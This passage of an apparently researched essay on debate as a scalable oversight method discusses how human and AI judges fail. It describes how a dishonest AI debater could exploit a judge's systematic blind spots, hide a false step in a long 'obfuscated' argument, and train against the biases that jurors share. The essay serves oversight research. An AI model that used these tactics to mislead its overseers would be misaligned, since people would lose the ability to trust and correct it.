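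Recchia and colleagues also found that many people in the first experiment caught the model's mistakes by asking questions until it contradicted itself. They point out that this would probably fail with a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken. When they reanalyzed an earlier and more encouraging experiment led by Bowman, they found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

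In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots. According to UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the institute and Anthropic regard systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a dishonest debater can exploit them. Suppose a judge misjudges 5% of the possible lines of argument on a question. A debater who picks a line blindly succeeds 5% of the time. If the debater can predict the judge's errors and choose among 20 unrelated lines, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Feedback that removed half of the judge's blind spots would lower this only to about 40%.

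A few wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes in models that learn from them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyze debaters who see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. They construct problems in which the best possible learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes is at least proportional to d × k, whatever learning method the debaters use. In ordinary learning from examples with k wrong labels, by contrast, the error rate can settle near the rate of wrong labels. These are worst cases, and typical problems may be milder, but they mean that a judge who is wrong in 12% of debates may train a model that is wrong considerably more often.

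### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In their physics debates, OpenAI researchers encountered long false arguments in which the opponent could not point out a flaw. Barnes described this problem in 2020, and UK AISI calls it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong. The honest debater knows the claim is false, perhaps from having solved the problem another way, so the argument must fail somewhere. But every step looks plausible, and the honest debater's best estimate is that each has a 99% chance of being true. The honest debater can therefore only guess which step is wrong, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

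Practice at judging does not solve this, because a sound argument of 100 steps can look the same as a flawed one. In the terms used earlier, the judge's sensitivity to such arguments is zero, so if half of them are true, she is right half the time, however trusting or suspicious she becomes. She learns from correctness feedback that the argument was false, but nobody, not even an expert, can tell her which step to look at more closely. By contrast, when NYU judges reviewed a lost debate, someone who had read the story could show them the passage that mattered.

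The problem hardly appeared in the NYU debates, so it may be confined to certain subjects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have designed a newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, to reduce the danger. Its second debater estimates how likely each step is to be true and doesn't have to name the false one. The protocol's guarantees are theoretical.

Another reply is to give the judge smaller questions. In a recursive debate, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement, as in the example of counting primes, until the judge has to decide only one small step. This could suit human learning well. A judge can decide many small steps in the time it takes to read one full debate, and when she is wrong, she learns exactly which claim she misjudged. Small claims are also easier to check, so researchers would have more correct answers to give her.

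The method still needs a debater who knows which step to attack. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use the example of a conference organizer checking a schedule for conflicts in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random finds the problem 1% of the time, and checking 20 different ones finds it 20% of the time. An opponent who knew about the conflict could point straight to it, but when an argument is obfuscated, the opponent doesn't know where the flaw is.

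People also make mistakes on small steps. Zhang and colleagues show that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to survive but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a judge gets each check right 98% of the time, a true claim survives 20 checks only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined result was unreliable.

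Some questions may not divide neatly into steps that can be judged separately. *automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and similar methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten steps that rest on the same mistaken assumption may each look well supported, and a judge who sees only one of them cannot tell that the others share it.

### Where correct answers would come from

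Michael and colleagues proposed training an AI judge on human verdicts and updating it with new verdicts as the debaters improve. The AI judge could then decide every training debate while people judged only a sample. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried a version of this in their 2024 self-play experiments, but their AI judge stayed the same while the debaters got better.

Collecting enough verdicts to refresh such a judge looks affordable. At the rates Khan and colleagues paid, 1,000 new verdicts would take at least 154 hours and cost at least $5,400. Twenty-one judges could finish them in about a day of work each. A larger group can collect verdicts faster, but human learning stays slow because each person has to see many debates.

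An AI judge trained on human verdicts also learns people's mistakes, and debaters can then practice exploiting those mistakes far more often than they could with real people. To avoid training on these mistakes, researchers would need correct answers from another source. They could hide a text from the judge, as in the hidden-passage task, or use mathematics and code, where software can check the result. The AI judge would then face the same gap between training questions and harder ones as human judges who get labels only for easy questions.

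A small test by Recchia and colleagues suggests that human questioning skill is hard to pass on to a model. They offered participants a bonus if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning. The model saw one of a participant's conversations and then answered a new question on the same topic. The new questions came from a set of 72 on which the model normally scored 75%. Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant's conversations raised the score to 84.9%. Showing a model a single conversation is much weaker than training it on thousands of verdicts, so the result doesn't rule out the proposal by Michael and colleagues.

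**Juries** don't need to be given the correct answers to reach a verdict. Carro and colleagues regrouped the individual verdicts from their human experiments and counted the votes. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterward. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. Most of this gain came from the debates, because individuals from the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time after reading one. Voting itself added between one and four points, and letting people discuss their verdicts added nothing.

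Majority voting helps only where most judges are right. For each of the four detective stories used by Liu and colleagues, the table below shows how often a majority of three judges would be right, based on judges' accuracy on that story and assuming they erred independently.

| Story | One judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | 72% | 81% |
| The Diamond Necklace | 66% | 73% |
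| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | 51% | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | 29% | 20% |

Most judges made the same mistake on the last story, and a jury makes it more often than a single judge does. Voudouris also warns that juries correct errors that differ from person to person but can amplify a bias that everyone shares. Training a debater against juries would give it an incentive to look for shared biases.

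AI judges share even more of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges based on Qwen3 models. A common formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are worth 1.04. Mixing models from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. This fits what Carro and colleagues found, since their AI panels did not become significantly more accurate when they grew from three judges to seven.

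Correctness feedback could also make human jurors more alike. If they all review the same lost debates and adopt the same advice, they may all make the same mistake when a debater adapts to that advice. Training separate groups of judges on different questions and debaters might keep their errors more varied, although nobody appears to have tested this.

The feedback for jurors would have to come from questions with known answers. Training jurors on the majority verdict would be risky because, on the story about the briefcase, the minority who had found the culprit would usually be told they were wrong. Researchers also need some known answers to measure how strongly jurors' errors are correlated, because they cannot tell from agreement alone whether jurors share an insight or a bias.

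Rotating debaters is a simpler change. During training, judges would see several models in random order, preferably from different developers, so they would gain less from learning tells that disappear with the next update. No published debate experiment appears to have tried this to train judges. It would probably slow learning at first, since a judge who has 24 practice debates with feedback would see each of six debaters only four times. It also wouldn't protect her if all six had learned to exploit the same weakness in her judgment.

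Rotating debaters would not require many more verified answers, because researchers could give each judge the same question with a different debater and use one answer to provide feedback to the whole group. They could also save some answers for debates with debaters the group had never seen, and use those debates to check from time to time whether the group's accuracy had fallen. If each check used 157 such debates, 21 judges would each need to spend a little more than an hour on it.
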